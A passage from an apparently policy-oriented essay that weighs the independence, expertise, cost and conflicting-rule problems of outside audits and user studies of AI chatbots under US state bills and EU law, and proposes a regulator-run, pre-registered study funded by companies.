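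People inside a company can learn which data exists and ask for it, while outside researchers applying under the Digital Services Act must guess what records a platform keeps. But the companies chose these evaluators and could end the arrangements. METR and Apollo Research are best known for studying dangerous capabilities and misbehaving models, and neither specialises in mental health or labour markets. A company could still use the same arrangement to study effects on users and society, for example by giving a team of psychologists access to its usage records and experiments.

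### Independence and expertise

Auditors who depend on a company for their next contract have a reason to be lenient. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution which found that both regulated firms and the outside auditors who checked them reported false data. FTI's findings against Pornhub show that a paid auditor can still be strict, but relying on that would be unwise. Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a shared fund, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. A regulator could also assign evaluators to companies.

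Few people have the right knowledge, and they move between the groups that are supposed to check one another. The Carnegie report on SB 53 that Ziosi co-wrote had 13 writers and five advisers. One writer now works for California's emergency services office and another for Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they can make evaluators reluctant to offend a likely future employer. Studies of users could draw on a much larger group, because universities and hospitals already employ many researchers who know how to run trials.

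Regulators need some expertise to understand what auditors send them. Illinois developers will send their audit reports to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, which are sensible choices for reviewing disaster risks but not studies of loneliness. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven members originally planned for SB 813's commission could not know enough about health care, finance, education and other fields that use AI. Under the bill, the commission would consult working groups to fill those gaps. For effects on users, a regulator could let a public health agency design a study and check only that the company had cooperated.

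### Cost and conflicting rules

User studies can be expensive, but the largest developers could afford them. Paying $50 to each of the depression trial's 116,000 participants, for example, would cost $5.8 million, before staff costs. That is about 1.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in the state laws, but 58% for a company with $10 million. A legal duty would therefore drive out small companies unless it were limited to the most popular products. Companies could also share the cost of a study that compared their products.

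Industry's main objection to the state laws is that they differ. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, told Bloomberg that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." OpenAI wants other states to copy Illinois. If the Massachusetts provision passed, a large developer could face three risk evaluations and a compliance review there each year, plus the Illinois audit. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with Google and OpenAI. Anthropic already gives METR deep access, so a duty of this kind might be easier for it to meet than for some of its competitors.

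States could avoid much of the duplication by accepting one another's compliance audits, since their laws are so similar. The NYU centre welcomes differing state laws, because they might push Congress to pass a strong national one. In June two members of Congress published a draft bill that would license auditors nationally and require large developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year.

Massachusetts also differs from Illinois in that outsiders would judge the danger itself. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to checking a car's brake lights and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. The comparison makes the evaluations sound excessive, but it also suggests that an Illinois audit could pass a dangerous model. OpenAI's more specific worry is that the evaluations would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. That would be a real drawback if companies had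 to wait for the results before releasing such models, though the state could not use the results to block a release.

Conflicting rules would do more damage to studies of users than to audits of paperwork. If five states each required a different depression questionnaire, a company would have to run five trials or ask every participant five sets of questions, and the results would be hard to combine. Europe has a related problem, because one company may have to assess the same chatbot under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars who fear that these assessments will conflict or hold back innovation, and others who think the AI Act's duties may create only an appearance of control.

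### A duty that companies could not easily avoid

A legal duty would probably work better if it left more decisions to regulators and fewer to the companies. For example, a regulator could list every chatbot with at least 45 million users in the EU, as the Commission already does for platforms. A public health agency could then choose one questionnaire and one research team for all of them. The companies would pay into a shared fund and run randomised experiments with features such as memory. The team would register the study in advance and publish the results whatever they were, so that nobody could withhold unfavourable findings.

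Most of these parts already exist separately, but no government has combined them for chatbots. Such a study would not measure the total effect of using a chatbot and would cover only the harms somebody had thought to ask about.

Legislators would still have to decide what happens after a bad result. If a memory feature raised the share of users with symptoms of depression by half a percentage point, the regulator could require a warning, make the feature optional or ban it. Companies would object less if legislators agreed on the measure before anyone knew whose product would do badly. If the law only required companies to publish their results, a company could leave its product unchanged, as Pornhub did after its audits.
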